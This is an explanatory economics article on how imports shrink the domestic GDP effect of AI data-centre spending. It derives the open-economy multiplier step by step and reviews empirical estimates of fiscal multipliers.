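# Imports and the open-economy multiplier: how much AI capital spending raises domestic output

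## What GDP counts when a company buys an AI data centre

The open-economy multiplier is the total rise in a country's output for each new dollar spent on domestic production, when people in that country also buy imports. It comes from Keynesian economics, which attributes short-run changes in output to changes in spending. Economists have used it mainly to judge government budgets, but since about 2024 a private investment boom has given it a new use. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and a handful of other very large technology companies, known as "hyperscalers", are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, the warehouse-sized buildings full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the computers come from abroad.

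AI capital spending here means spending on data-centre buildings, servers, chips, networking and power equipment for AI. Before applying any theory of multipliers, we need to establish which of those dollars GDP counts.

### Output as value added

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles gross domestic product (GDP) for the United States, treats GDP and "value added" as the same thing. Its *Glossary* defines them as the value of what industry and government produce, less the value of the goods and services they use up in producing it. A firm that buys $60 of parts and sells the finished machine for $100 has added $40. GDP is the sum of the value added by every producer in the country, so no part is counted twice.

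Every dollar of value added is also somebody's income, and somebody buys the final product, so statisticians can reach the total by three routes: production, income or expenditure. The expenditure route gets into the news because, as BEA (2025) explains, it is the only one with data ready in time for the first estimate, about 30 days after a quarter ends. It uses the textbook formula:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

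C is what households buy, I is investment, G is what governments buy, X is exports and M is imports. An AI data centre and its servers belong in I. Investment includes machinery, software, buildings and research, but not inputs that firms use once, such as the electricity the servers consume, as The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* points out.

### A $100 server from abroad

Suppose an American company buys a server for $100, and foreign workers in foreign factories made all of it. Investment rises by $100 because the server is a capital good. Imports (M), which are subtracted in calculating GDP, also rise by $100, so GDP does not change. Measuring GDP by production or income gives the same result, because no American producer added any value and no American earned a wage or a profit from making the server.

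Buying the imported server did not reduce domestic output by $100, although BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), which reported 4.3 percent annualised growth for that quarter, calls imports "a subtraction in the calculation of GDP". The subtraction only removes spending already counted in C, I or G. In St. Louis Fed's *How Do Imports Affect GDP?* (2018), for example, a $30,000 imported car enters consumption as +$30,000 and imports as −$30,000. Retail sales and inventory records don't separate foreign goods from domestic ones, so BEA adds up all spending and then subtracts total imports.

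Plenty of purchases are neither wholly foreign nor wholly domestic. The dollar figures below are invented, but the entries follow the rules.

| What the company buys | Investment | Imports | Change in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server made entirely abroad, $100 | +$100 | +$100 | $0 |
| The same server, plus $10 to a US firm to install it | +$110 | +$100 | +$10 |
| Server assembled in the US from $70 of imported parts, $100 | +$100 | +$70 | +$30 |
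| Server made entirely in the US, $100 | +$100 | $0 | +$100 |

The breakdown of GDP growth by category can mislead when a server is imported in one quarter and installed in the next. Suppose the imported server arrives in March and sits in an American warehouse until April. In the first quarter, imports rise by $100 and so do inventories, which are part of investment. In the second quarter, the server moves into a data centre, so equipment investment rises by $100 and inventories fall by $100. GDP is correctly unchanged in both quarters, but a table of second-quarter growth by category will show equipment adding $100 with no matching import.

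Chips designed in the US but made abroad are harder to account for. If a US company designed the chip and earns $40 of the imported server's $100 price, that $40 is American value added, and the accounts should record it as an export that offsets part of the import. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, warn that the statistics may miss some of this income, in which case the true change in GDP is above zero.

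The cancelling entries cover only the purchase itself. If the company would otherwise have bought an American server, or if it called off a $100 building job to pay for the import, GDP is $100 lower than it would have been. The entries for the imported server are the same whether or not it replaced domestic spending.

### What is in a data centre, and who makes it

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, put the cost of a typical campus for training AI models at roughly $8.2 billion. The campus draws 200 megawatts, about as much electricity as 170,000 average American households use. About $5.6 billion goes on computing equipment, $2.2 billion on the facility and $0.4 billion on extra power infrastructure. The equipment consists mostly of about 1,170 racks, which are tall cabinets packed with Nvidia chips.

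Three American firms, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, do most of the chip design, according to Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy. Asian firms, above all TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea, manufacture most of the chips, though some new American plants have begun production with public subsidies. The chips also need fast memory. Samsung and its Korean rival SK Hynix supply roughly 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the standard kind, according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve economists (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026). The American firm Micron also makes memory.

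Next, the servers are assembled, either under a brand such as Dell, Hewlett Packard or Supermicro or by a Taiwanese contractor such as Quanta or Foxconn. Assembly is spread over Asia, the United States and Mexico, and it is the hardest stage to trace because a rack contains thousands of cheaper components. A second Federal Reserve note, *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff, 2026), puts the foreign share of high-tech equipment at about 90 percent.

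Construction, unlike the equipment, is mostly American value added. Local crews pour the concrete, run the cables and install the cooling, and utilities and their contractors build the substations and high-voltage connections. Some of what they install is foreign: Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* lists electrical equipment and cooling systems among AI-related imports. Roughly two-thirds of the money for a campus buys equipment that adds little to US GDP at the time of purchase, so the remaining third pays for most of the domestic production.

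### How much companies are spending

In the broadest current measure, Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment in them is about 2½ percent of US GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year. That is already more than the telecom and fibre boom of the late 1990s reached. Van Nieuwerburgh expects spending to keep climbing, with total investment averaging about 3.6 percent of GDP a year over 2025–2032, if developers complete the 183 gigawatts of capacity he projects by the end of that period.

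A figure that often appears next to Furman's measures something else, and the two are close mostly by luck. Van Nieuwerburgh adds up the capital expenditure of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent), which was about $97 billion in 2020 and over $400 billion in 2025, and is projected to exceed $800 billion in 2026. These totals come from company accounts and cover spending worldwide. Soto and colleagues note that they also include land and spending unrelated to AI, and leave out capacity that the companies lease from other owners.

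Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, defines the spending more narrowly. Furman's 2½ percent includes all computers and communications equipment, even office laptops and telephone networks that companies would have bought anyway. Epoch AI extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending as a share of GDP to the present and counts only the spending above it. For networking, it replaces the official category, in which telecom equipment far outweighs data-centre equipment, with its own estimate from industry data. It then adds data-centre construction.

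When Furman subtracts a 2015–2022 trend, his figure for the third quarter of 2026 falls to 1.3 percent of GDP. The above-trend figure is the better base for estimating the effect of AI in particular, though nobody can observe the trend. Epoch AI acknowledges that its method counts too little if businesses are cutting back on ordinary computers to pay for AI, and too much if they are buying more of them. Soto and colleagues expect such baselines to become less reliable over time. The choice of base matters because any multiplier applies to it, and 2½ percent is nearly twice 1.3 percent.

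### Multipliers and leakages

When a company pays an electrician in Virginia $100 to wire a server hall, GDP rises by $100 at once, because the wiring is domestic production. The electrician then pays some tax, saves a little and spends the rest, part of it at a local restaurant. The restaurant's staff spend part of their extra income in turn. Each round of spending is smaller than the one before, until the rounds become negligible. The multiplier is the total rise in GDP, across all rounds, for each dollar of the original domestic spending.

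Each round of spending is smaller than the last because of leakages, which are money that leaves the domestic chain of spending and income. Taxes, saving and imports are all leakages, so some money leaks out when the electrician buys a Korean television. The marginal propensity to import is the share of each extra dollar of income spent on imports.

When an American company buys a $100 imported server, the money goes abroad before any American has earned anything, so there is no first round of domestic income for later rounds to build on. The share of the initial spending that goes abroad is its import content, which can be very different from the marginal propensity to import. American households spend most of an extra dollar at home, while American companies buying AI servers send most of the money overseas. The next section derives the multiplier formula, which includes both numbers as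 separate terms.

Much of the research on multipliers concerns "fiscal" multipliers, those for government spending and taxes. The same logic applies to private spending, as long as the spending is new and not simply a response to the higher incomes that the multiplier is supposed to explain. The electrician's $100 goes through the same rounds whether the Pentagon or Microsoft pays the bill, and a dollar of government spending (G) counts as much in the GDP formula as a dollar of investment (I).

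Multipliers measured on government purchases are a less reliable guide to the size of the effect when a company builds. A company that builds with its own profits might otherwise have paid the cash to shareholders, who would have spent some of it. Companies also tend to build when they expect good times, so it is hard to separate the effects of the building from those of the conditions that prompted it. Military budgets, by contrast, often rise for reasons unconnected with the business cycle, which is a large part of why economists have measured multipliers on government purchases. The multiplier also depends on what the money buys. Menzie Chinn, in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), suspects that the multiplier on most AI capital spending is small, with the construction of data centres and power stations as the exception.

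### Three questions that get mixed up

In September 2025 Furman calculated that, without data centres and information-processing technology, the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent in the first half of that year. Fortune (2025) reported this as growth "almost entirely driven" by such investment. A year later he estimated in a simulation that the data-centre boom had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent. The two figures are compatible because the first comes from what Furman called "a mechanical accounting exercise" and the second from a counterfactual. He had begun by drawing this distinction in an interview published as Buyside Digest's *Half Of U.S. Growth Is Just Data Centers & AI*.

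The 2025 figure is an accounting measure. Analysts divide GDP growth over a period among the categories of spending, and the share assigned to each category is its growth contribution. This doesn't show what caused the growth. The contribution also depends on the change in spending rather than its level. If companies spent $840 billion this year and $840 billion again next year, the contribution to next year's growth would be zero, even if the spending still employed many electricians. The contribution also depends heavily on whether the analyst subtracts imports, and Carpinelli and colleagues show that doing so makes it much smaller.

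The 0.3 percent is a counterfactual effect, the gap between actual GDP and what GDP would have been without the boom. Nobody can observe the second number, so it has to come from a model. Furman used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, and cautions in *What If?* that other models would give other answers. The counterfactual effect includes the multiplier and subtracts whatever might have been produced if the data centres had not been built, such as houses that builders never started because interest rates were higher. A growth contribution is also measured in different units. It is usually a share of an annualised quarterly rate, so a contribution of 0.4 percentage points in one quarter raises the level of GDP by only about 0.1 percent.

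Subtracting imports when calculating GDP does not understate current American output, because imports were never part of that output. Axios suggests that AI may matter more to the economy than the headline statistics show, because imports offset part of the investment. That is a fair point about demand, or about what the equipment may do later, but it is wrong about current American output.

The remaining question is whether AI will let people produce more with the same work. Fiori and colleagues describe a costly build-up phase, followed by one in which productivity gains spread through the economy, and they place the present boom in the build-up. Some output from AI will count towards GDP before those gains spread. A household's chatbot subscription counts as consumption as soon as the household pays for it, whereas a car maker's subscription is an intermediate input and raises GDP only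 if the car maker ends up adding more value. The aggregate productivity gain looks small so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attribute the recent pickup in US productivity mostly to things that came before generative AI, though they think large effects are likely in time. Furman leaves productivity out of his simulation. A multiplier also leaves it out, because a data centre raises GDP by the same amount during construction whether it later stands idle or transforms an industry.

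## The open-economy multiplier, derived step by step

### From public works to foreign trade

Around 1930, British politicians argued over whether public works could reduce the country's high unemployment. Richard Kahn, a Cambridge economist and colleague of John Maynard Keynes, published the first proper calculation of their effect on employment in June 1931, in an *Economic Journal* article called "The Relation of Home Investment to Unemployment". Kahn divided the jobs into primary and secondary employment. Primary employment covers the people on the site and those who make and transport the materials. Secondary employment is the jobs created when these people spend their wages. Kahn's multiplier was the ratio of total employment to primary employment. Many of the workers who make a data centre's most expensive materials live in Asia, so much of the primary employment is foreign.

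In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes turned this ratio of jobs into a ratio of incomes. His multiplier, k, is the amount by which national income rises for each extra unit of investment. The multiplier depends on the marginal propensity to consume, the share of each extra dollar of income that people spend. If they spend nine-tenths of it, k is 10.

Keynes thought the multiplier in any real country was below 10. A typical modern community might spend about 80 percent of extra income, which gives a multiplier of 5 without foreign trade. In a country where foreign trade makes up 20 percent of consumption and the government borrows to support the unemployed, Keynes thought the multiplier might be as low as 2 or 3. Trade alone accounts for most of that drop. If households spend 80 cents of an extra dollar and a fifth of the 80 cents goes abroad, 64 cents become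 domestic income, and the multiplier is 1/(1 − 0.64), or about 2.8. Keynes therefore expected swings in investment to affect employment less in Britain, which traded heavily, than in the United States. The chapter also mentions that a country may recover part of the income it loses to imports through "favourable repercussions", because its imports raise incomes abroad and foreigners then buy more from it.

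Roy Harrod, an Oxford economist, had by then derived a multiplier from trade alone. In his *International Economics* (1933), households spend all their income, a fixed share of it on foreign goods, and imports always equal exports. If that share is 30 percent, an extra dollar of exports raises national income by 1/0.3, or $3.33, because income has to rise until people buy an extra dollar of imports. In the early 1940s, Lloyd Metzler and Fritz Machlup worked out the algebra of the repercussions Keynes had mentioned, for two or more countries whose incomes affect one another.

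### Adding up the rounds

Suppose the electrician in Virginia who earns $100 for wiring a server hall faces a tax rate, t, of 25 percent and has a marginal propensity to consume out of after-tax income, c, of 0.8. The electrician pays $25 in tax, saves $15 and spends $60. That $60 is c(1 − t), or 0.6, of the original income. If $15 of the $60 buys imports, the marginal propensity to import, m, is 0.15, because economists measure it against the whole $100 of income. The other $45 of spending buys American goods and services.

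The Americans who sold those goods now have $45 of new income. If they behave as the electrician did, they spend 45 percent of it at home, which is $20.25, and the next group spends 45 percent of that. The total rise in GDP is

100 × (1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + 0.45³ + …)

To find the sum in the brackets, call it S and write r for 0.45. Multiplying S by r gives every term in the series except the first, so S − rS = 1 and S = 1/(1 − r). Since r is what households spend minus what they spend on imports, c(1 − t) − m, the multiplier is

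k = 1 / (1 − c(1 − t) + m)

With c(1 − t) = 0.6 and m = 0.15, k is 1/0.55, or 1.82, so the electrician's $100 raises GDP by $182. In a closed economy, where m is zero, the same c(1 − t) would give a multiplier of 2.5. In the open economy, the first four rounds account for 96 percent of the total, so the result depends little on the later rounds of the infinite series.

These values are illustrative but not unusual. *The Multiplier Effect in Closed and Open Economies*, a chapter of an online macroeconomics textbook, applies the same formula to the 2009 US stimulus with c at 0.75, a tax rate of 28 percent and m at 0.12, and gets a multiplier of 1.72.

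### The same formula as an equilibrium

The second derivation skips the rounds and asks what level of income is consistent with everybody's spending. Let A stand for the spending on domestic production that does not depend on current domestic income, such as the building of data centres. Households spend c(1 − t)Y out of national income Y, and mY of this goes on imports. Income has to equal the spending on what the country produces:

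Y = A + c(1 − t)Y − mY

Moving the terms in Y to the left and dividing gives Y = A / (1 − c(1 − t) + m), so each extra dollar of A raises Y by k, as before.

This version makes it easier to see why income stops rising at $1.82. When income is $1.82 higher, saving and tax take 40 percent of the increase, or 73 cents, and imports take 15 percent, or 27 cents. Together these leakages equal the one dollar of new spending. At any lower level of income they would be less than a dollar, and income would keep rising. Keynes made much the same argument for a closed economy. He reasoned that the public will not save more until its income is higher, so extra investment has to raise income by enough to bring out the saving.

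Neither derivation shows how long the multiplier takes to work. Keynes distinguished the logic of the multiplier, which holds at every moment, from the gradual effects of an expansion that suppliers did not foresee. When construction workers first arrive in a town with wages to spend, the shops may have no extra goods to sell. Prices rise, some customers put off their purchases, and the shops run down their stocks. For a while people consume a smaller share of their extra income than usual, and the fall in stocks offsets part of the new investment. Production of consumer goods then catches up. Keynes expected this to happen quickly unless those industries were already working near capacity.

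A one-time dollar of construction spending adds $1.82 to GDP in total, spread over the months it takes people to re-spend it. If companies spend an extra dollar every year, annual GDP settles $1.82 higher and stays there until they stop. The extra income then fades over the same rounds of spending.

### Two import shares

The formula for k starts counting at the first dollar of domestic production, which suits the electrician's wages but not a rack of imported servers. If the import content of the spending is μ, a dollar of AI capital spending leaves only 1 − μ of domestic production for the multiplier to work on:

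Effect per dollar = (1 − μ)k

If k is 1.82 and three-quarters of the spending goes directly to imports, each dollar raises GDP by 0.25 × 1.82, or $0.45. The increase is $0.91 if half goes to imports and $0.18 if nine-tenths does. With these household propensities, spending raises GDP by less than its own amount when its import content exceeds 45 percent.

The two shares are easy to confuse, partly because economists measure m against income and μ against spending. As a share of spending, imports are 25 percent for the electrician's household ($15 of $60) and may be 75 or 90 percent for the company that built the server hall.

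The table compares the correct calculation with four mistakes that are easy to make. It uses a dollar of AI hardware with 90 percent import content, close to the foreign share that the Federal Reserve economists Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff gave for high-tech equipment.

| Calculation for $1 of hardware | Arithmetic | Rise in GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore trade altogether | 1/0.4 | $2.50 |
| Use k and forget the first round | 1/0.55 | $1.82 |
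| Assume hardware has an economy-wide import share of 15 percent | 0.85 × 1.82 | $1.55 |
| Put the hardware's import share in the place of m | 1/(0.4 + 0.9) | $0.77 |
| Use each share where it belongs | 0.10 × 1.82 | $0.18 |

The third row is the most natural mistake, since American imports are roughly 15 percent of GDP and an analyst may have no better number. It overstates the effect more than eightfold. The fourth row uses the right import share for hardware but treats the first dollar as wholly domestic. It then has households spending 90 cents of each extra dollar of income on imports, although they spend only 60 cents of it in total.

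Van Nieuwerburgh's typical training campus, including construction, costs $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is for computing equipment. If 90 percent of that equipment is foreign and everything else is American, μ for the whole campus is about 0.61 and the effect per dollar is 0.70. Counting the foreign share of electrical and cooling equipment would raise μ somewhat, while counting the part of an imported server's price that American chip designers earn would lower it somewhat.

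For AI spending, μ deserves more attention than k. Lowering m from 0.15 to 0.10 would raise k from 1.82 to 2, an increase of 10 percent. Raising μ from 0.75 to 0.9 would cut the effect on domestic output per dollar spent by 60 percent.

The same distinction matters for government budgets. Palley (2009), in *Imports and the income-expenditure model*, corrected the textbook model's treatment of imports and found that government spending has a larger advantage over tax cuts than economists usually suppose. With the numbers above, a $1 tax cut in the textbook version leads households to spend 80 cents, the multiplier applies to all of it, and GDP rises by $1.45. But if households spend a quarter of those 80 cents on imports, only 60 cents reach American producers and GDP rises by $1.09. A dollar the government pays to American workers still raises GDP by $1.82. Using a more elaborate model, Cacciatore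 and Traum (2019), in *Trade Flows and Fiscal Multipliers*, list the import share of public goods relative to private ones among three factors that decide how trade affects the multiplier, along with how the government finances its budget and the currency in which exporters set their prices.

### When some of the money comes back

The 75 cents that go abroad become income in Taiwan, South Korea or Mexico, and people there spend some of it on American goods. Economists call this extra demand the foreign repercussion, and the steps so far have left it out.

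To work it out, treat the rest of the world as one country. Suppose foreigners put 50 cents of each extra dollar of income into saving and tax and spend 5 cents on American goods, which leaves 45 cents for their own. American households behave as before, with 40 cents going to saving and tax and 15 cents to imports. Writing Y for the rise in American output and Y* for the rise in foreign output, a dollar of AI spending with μ = 0.75 gives two equations:

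Y = 0.25 + 0.45Y + 0.05Y*

Y* = 0.75 + 0.45Y* + 0.15Y

The first equation adds up the domestic part of the data centre, American households' spending on American goods, and foreign purchases of American goods. The second does the same for the rest of the world. Solving them together gives Y = 0.59 and Y* = 1.53.

The extra 14 cents for the United States, compared with 0.45, come from foreign spending on American goods. Foreign producers receive the 75 cents, plus about 7 cents that Americans spend on imports out of their higher income. Foreign households respend this money among themselves until foreign income has risen by about $1.49. They spend 5 percent of that, or 7 cents, on American goods, and the American multiplier raises the effect on U.S. output to nearly 14 cents. A second round adds less than half a cent.

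As a check, saving and tax across the two countries should absorb exactly the original dollar once income stops changing, because imports only move income from one country to the other. They absorb 40 percent of 0.59 and 50 percent of 1.53, which add up to one dollar.

| Import content μ | US output, no repercussion | US output, with repercussion | Foreign output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
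| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 1.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 1.86 |

World output rises by a little over $2 in every row. Import content mostly determines where the income appears and changes the total very little. The repercussion also becomes relatively more important as μ rises. A server made entirely abroad adds nothing to American GDP at first, but in this model it eventually adds 17 cents.

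That result depends heavily on the 5 cents, which is a guess. If foreigners spent 2 cents of an extra dollar on American goods, the American effect at μ = 0.75 would be 0.51, and if they spent 10 cents it would be 0.71. Foreign output depends just as much on how much foreigners save and pay in tax. If most of the money becomes company profit and they put 80 cents of each extra dollar into saving and tax instead of 50, foreign output rises by 0.98 rather than 1.53, although the American effect barely changes, at 0.54.

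### What has to hold for the arithmetic to work

The multiplier assumes that both countries have spare workers and machines. An electrician who would otherwise have wired a hospital adds nothing to GDP by wiring a data centre. Keynes limited the theory to economies below full employment, and thought that at full employment more investment would only push up prices. The United States has not been in a slump during the AI boom, so at least some of the people building data centres probably left other work to do it.

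This multiplier assumes that interest rates stay where they are. When incomes rise, people want to hold more money for everyday purchases, and unless the central bank supplies it, interest rates go up and some investors drop their plans. In the online textbook chapter's example of the 2009 stimulus, each extra dollar of income cuts investment by about 19 cents, and the multiplier falls from 1.72 to 1.30. The same feedback in the AI example would lower k from 1.82 to 1.36 and the effect per dollar, at μ = 0.75, from 0.45 to 0.34. Keynes listed higher interest rates first among the things that could offset public works. He added that a boom makes capital goods more expensive for everyone else who wants to invest, which fits data centres rather well. A full model of the economy, such as the one Furman used, can allow for these adjustments.

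Prices must also stay fixed, so suppliers must meet new orders by producing more. If they can't, they charge more, and the spending raises their profits but not output. The fixed-price assumption is least plausible for AI chips, which a few foreign firms supply.

The propensities also need to stay constant, but there are reasons to think they don't. Keynes expected people to consume a smaller share of extra income as employment rose, partly because more of the income would go to business owners, who save more. A large boom would therefore have a smaller multiplier than a small one. Imports may have the same effect. Charles, Dallery and Marie (2014) present historical data showing that import propensities decline during recessions, and argue that this is one reason multipliers are larger then. If m is low in a recession, it is presumably higher in a boom. An analyst who applied k from a recession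 to the AI build-out would then overestimate the increase in output, even with the right μ.

### Households that save now and spend later

In the formula, the electrician never spends the $15 saved. Real people mostly save to spend later, and much recent work in macroeconomics accounts for this. *The Intertemporal Keynesian Cross* (Auclert, Rognlie and Straub, 2018) replaces the single number c with a table of how much of the income arriving in any year households spend in each year. In this framework, the table is all one needs to know about households to trace how a change in government spending or taxes affects output over time.

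Lian, Mukhin and Wolf (2026), in *Importing Aggregate Demand*, bring the same idea to trade. They study a small open economy whose foreign customers start to spend more, which is roughly the position of a chip-exporting country when American companies build data centres. Their starting point is a one-period model close to the one above:

Rise in domestic consumption = [γ × MPC / (1 − (1 − γ) × MPC)] × rise in foreign demand

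Here γ is the economy's openness, the share of spending that crosses the border, and MPC is the marginal propensity to consume. The numerator is the first round, in which households spend part of the income from exports. The denominator adds the later rounds. With γ at 0.3, 23 percent of the foreign boom passes through to domestic consumption if the MPC is 0.5, 73 percent if it is 0.9, and all of it if it is 1. The last case is Harrod's, in which nobody saves and imports are the only leakage.

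An exporting country also has a currency, and the simple formula ignores it. If households spend their export earnings quickly, they buy more imports, trade stays close to balance and the exchange rate has little reason to move. If they save the money, the country as a whole builds up claims on foreigners. Currency traders have to hold those claims, they want a reward for the risk, and the country's currency rises in value. Its exports become dearer and imports cheaper, which cancels part of the boom. Lian and colleagues describe a "race" between these two forces, and they derive the share of the foreign boom that ends up as domestic consumption and GDP rather than a stronger currency:

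Share = α / (α + ϑϕ)

The first term, α, is larger when households spend windfalls sooner. ϑ measures how strongly trade responds to the exchange rate, and ϕ measures how reluctant traders are to take on currency risk. With the parameters Lian and colleagues use for illustration, the share is about 97 percent if households spend 25 percent of a windfall within a quarter, and about half if they spend 5 percent. In the extreme case of a single representative household that spreads every windfall over an endless life, the share is zero and all the adjustment comes through the exchange rate.

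Their full model has two kinds of household. A little over half the population spends a windfall slowly, and the rest spend about a third of it within a quarter. Lian and colleagues chose this mix to match evidence on how people spend unexpected income over the first five years. The share is about 78 percent, below the 97 percent in the simpler version because households in the data take longer to spend than in that version. This suggests that most of a foreign boom arrives as real activity.

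These results apply when the exporting country's central bank leaves the real interest rate unchanged. If the bank follows a conventional policy rule, raising rates as inflation picks up, the tightening lowers consumption by almost 40 percent of the original foreign boom, and the share that gets through falls by about half. A central bank that kept the prices of domestic goods completely stable would let through only about 11 percent. The figure of 1.53 for foreign output in the two-country example therefore holds only if foreign central banks leave real rates unchanged. A central bank in Taipei or Seoul that worried about overheating could offset much of that output.

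Lian and colleagues also find that once a country is reasonably open, it matters surprisingly little how open it is. A country that sells a smaller share of its output abroad gets a smaller first round from a foreign boom, but it also loses less to imports in each later round. When households eventually spend everything, the two effects cancel exactly, because one number, γ, determines both the first round and the later ones. With AI capital spending, the import share differs between the first round and the later ones. In the example, American buyers send 75 percent of the first round abroad, while American households send only 25 percent of their later spending there, so the small leakage in later rounds cannot make up for the large one at the start.

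## Estimates of the multiplier from government spending

The electrician's multiplier of 1.82 came from illustrative propensities and assumed that interest rates and prices don't change. Economists have also estimated the multiplier from how GDP changed after governments changed their spending. But governments may spend more because of a slump, or because a boom has raised tax revenue, so simply comparing spending with growth confuses the effects of spending with its causes. Much of the work in these studies is finding changes in spending that the state of the economy did not cause.

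### Open and closed economies

Ilzetzki, Mendoza and Végh (2013), in *How big (small?) are fiscal multipliers?*, assembled quarterly data for 44 countries, 24 of them developing, with the longest series running from 1960 to 2007. They used Olivier Blanchard and Roberto Perotti's 2002 assumption that a government needs at least three months to notice a change in the economy and adjust its purchases. They ran regressions to predict each quarter's GDP and government consumption (running costs such as salaries and supplies) from the previous four quarters. Under the assumption, the unpredicted part of government consumption can't be a reaction to that quarter's GDP, so any link between it and the unpredicted part of GDP must run from spending to output.

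Ilzetzki and colleagues divided the extra GDP by the extra government spending, first for the quarter when spending rose and then cumulatively, discounting later years. The long-run figure is the closest to k because both add up every round of spending, but unlike k it includes the responses of central banks and private investors.

"How Big (Small?) Are Fiscal Multipliers?" classifies a country as open if its exports and imports together exceeded 60 percent of GDP, which makes 28 countries open and 16 closed. In the closed economies, a dollar of government consumption raised GDP by 61 cents in the first quarter and by $1.10 in the long run. In the open economies, it lowered GDP by an estimated 46 cents in the long run, but the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero at any horizon. The difference between the groups was statistically significant for the first five years. Dividing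 countries by size gave similar results, with a long-run multiplier of about 1 for the ten largest economies and −0.2 for the rest.

The formula predicts the right direction but not the right size. Even if the electrician's household spent all of its 60 cents on imports, k would still be 1, because the first dollar of domestic production counts. Governments also buy little from abroad. Cacciatore and Traum give an import share of about 11 percent for public purchases in Australia, Britain and Canada. Import leakage alone could therefore hardly push the multiplier below 0.9. For the multiplier to be near zero, government spending has to reduce someone else's spending on domestic output.

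### Fixed and floating currencies

The gap is even wider when the same data are sorted by exchange-rate policy. Where the central bank held the currency at or near a fixed rate, the multiplier was 0.15 at first and 1.4 in the long run. Where the currency floated, the multiplier was negative throughout and reached −0.69.

The textbook explanation is the Mundell–Fleming model, which Robert Mundell and Marcus Fleming developed in the early 1960s. Extra government spending raises output and interest rates. Higher rates attract foreign investors, who must buy the country's currency, and this puts upward pressure on its value. If the exchange rate is fixed, the central bank must create more money to keep the currency from rising, which brings interest rates back down and preserves the gain in output. If the currency floats, the central bank leaves the money supply unchanged and lets the currency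 rise. Exports then become more expensive for foreigners and imports become cheaper at home, and in the textbook case net exports fall by as much as government spending rose.

Ilzetzki and colleagues found only weak evidence for that chain of events. Floating currencies rose at first, but the current account, which is the trade balance plus income from abroad, did not worsen more than it did under fixed exchange rates. Interest rates differed more clearly. In the year after an unexpected increase in government spending worth 1 percent of GDP, central banks with fixed exchange rates cut their policy rates by a cumulative 0.3 percentage points, while those with floating currencies raised theirs by an average of 0.25. Household consumption rose under fixed exchange rates and fell under floating ones. Monetary policy therefore explains the result better than trade does.

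Ilzetzki and colleagues split their sample by one characteristic at a time, and found an average multiplier of 1.1 for closed economies and −0.69 for countries with floating currencies. The United States belongs to both groups, since its currency floats and it trades little enough to count as closed, so neither average is an estimate for the United States.

Evidence from the euro area comes closer to showing the effect of import leakage alone, because its members share a currency and exchange rates between them can't move. Lambertini and Proebsting (2022) used OECD forecasts to identify unexpected changes in government spending in twelve euro countries between 1999 and 2018, and found that cuts improved net exports. An earlier version of the study, *Fiscal Policy, Relative Prices and Net Exports in a Currency Union*, attributes the whole improvement to a fall in imports, since exports did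 not rise.

### How trade can raise the multiplier

Trade can also raise the multiplier. When a government buys mostly domestic goods, their price rises relative to foreign goods. Each unit of exports then buys more imports, which makes residents better off, so they cut consumption and investment by less than in a closed economy. Some buyers also switch to the cheaper imports, which hurts domestic producers. Cacciatore and Traum show that the first effect can outweigh the second even when the trade balance worsens.

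Cacciatore and Traum fitted a detailed model to Canadian and American data from 1992 to 2007 to estimate how trade changes fiscal multipliers. In the model, a dollar of Canadian government spending raised GDP after five years by 6 to 15 cents more than in an identical Canada without trade. Income tax cuts did less in the trading economy, because they make domestic goods cheaper relative to imports. Nobody has observed a Canada without trade, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the model. The result also depends on changes in the relative price of domestic goods. When Cacciatore and Traum held that price constant, trade lowered the spending multiplier.

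Their result is compatible with the one from 44 countries, since an average over open economies can hide large differences in what governments buy. The gain depends on the government importing a much smaller share of its purchases than the private sector does. In the estimated model, the government's import share is a third of households'. In the simplest version of the theory, with government spending at a fifth of GDP, capital earning a third of income and trade always balanced, the government's import share has to be below about an eighth of the private sector's for there to be a gain.

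AI capital spending is at the opposite extreme. If 75 percent of it goes abroad, compared with 25 percent of household spending, the ratio is 3. Such spending raises the price of foreign goods relative to American ones, so the mechanism that helped Canada would work against the United States.

### Why investment goods have smaller multipliers

AI companies buy buildings and machines, whereas most multiplier estimates concern a government's running costs. Boehm (2020), in *Government consumption and investment*, measured the two kinds of purchase separately. In theory, firms can easily postpone investment because capital goods last a long time. A firm planning to build an office block this year loses little by waiting until next year, so it waits if government demand for the same builders raises the cost. People are much less willing to postpone meals. In Boehm's 2018 working version, a given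 rise in the real interest rate reduces private investment nearly 80 times as much, in percentage terms, as private consumption. In the model, a temporary one-dollar increase in government investment therefore displaces most of a dollar of private investment. The multipliers after a year are 0.14 for government investment and 0.77 for government consumption.

Boehm used data on 17 OECD countries from 2003 to 2016. Boehm kept the assumption that governments can't react within a quarter, but also subtracted the spending that OECD forecasters had expected, because companies may act on spending they see coming. After two years, the multiplier was 0.85 for government consumption and −0.06 for government investment. By then, each dollar of government investment had reduced private investment by 75 cents. Net exports fell by more than 50 cents per dollar in the first year after either kind of spending,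 so trade can't explain the gap between the two multipliers.

The estimate for investment is imprecise, with a margin of error from roughly −0.75 to 0.63. The difference between the two multipliers is just short of statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Boehm's *Government Spending and Durable Goods* found a similar pattern in American data, with output rising by about 50 cents less per dollar when the government bought durable goods instead of nondurable ones.

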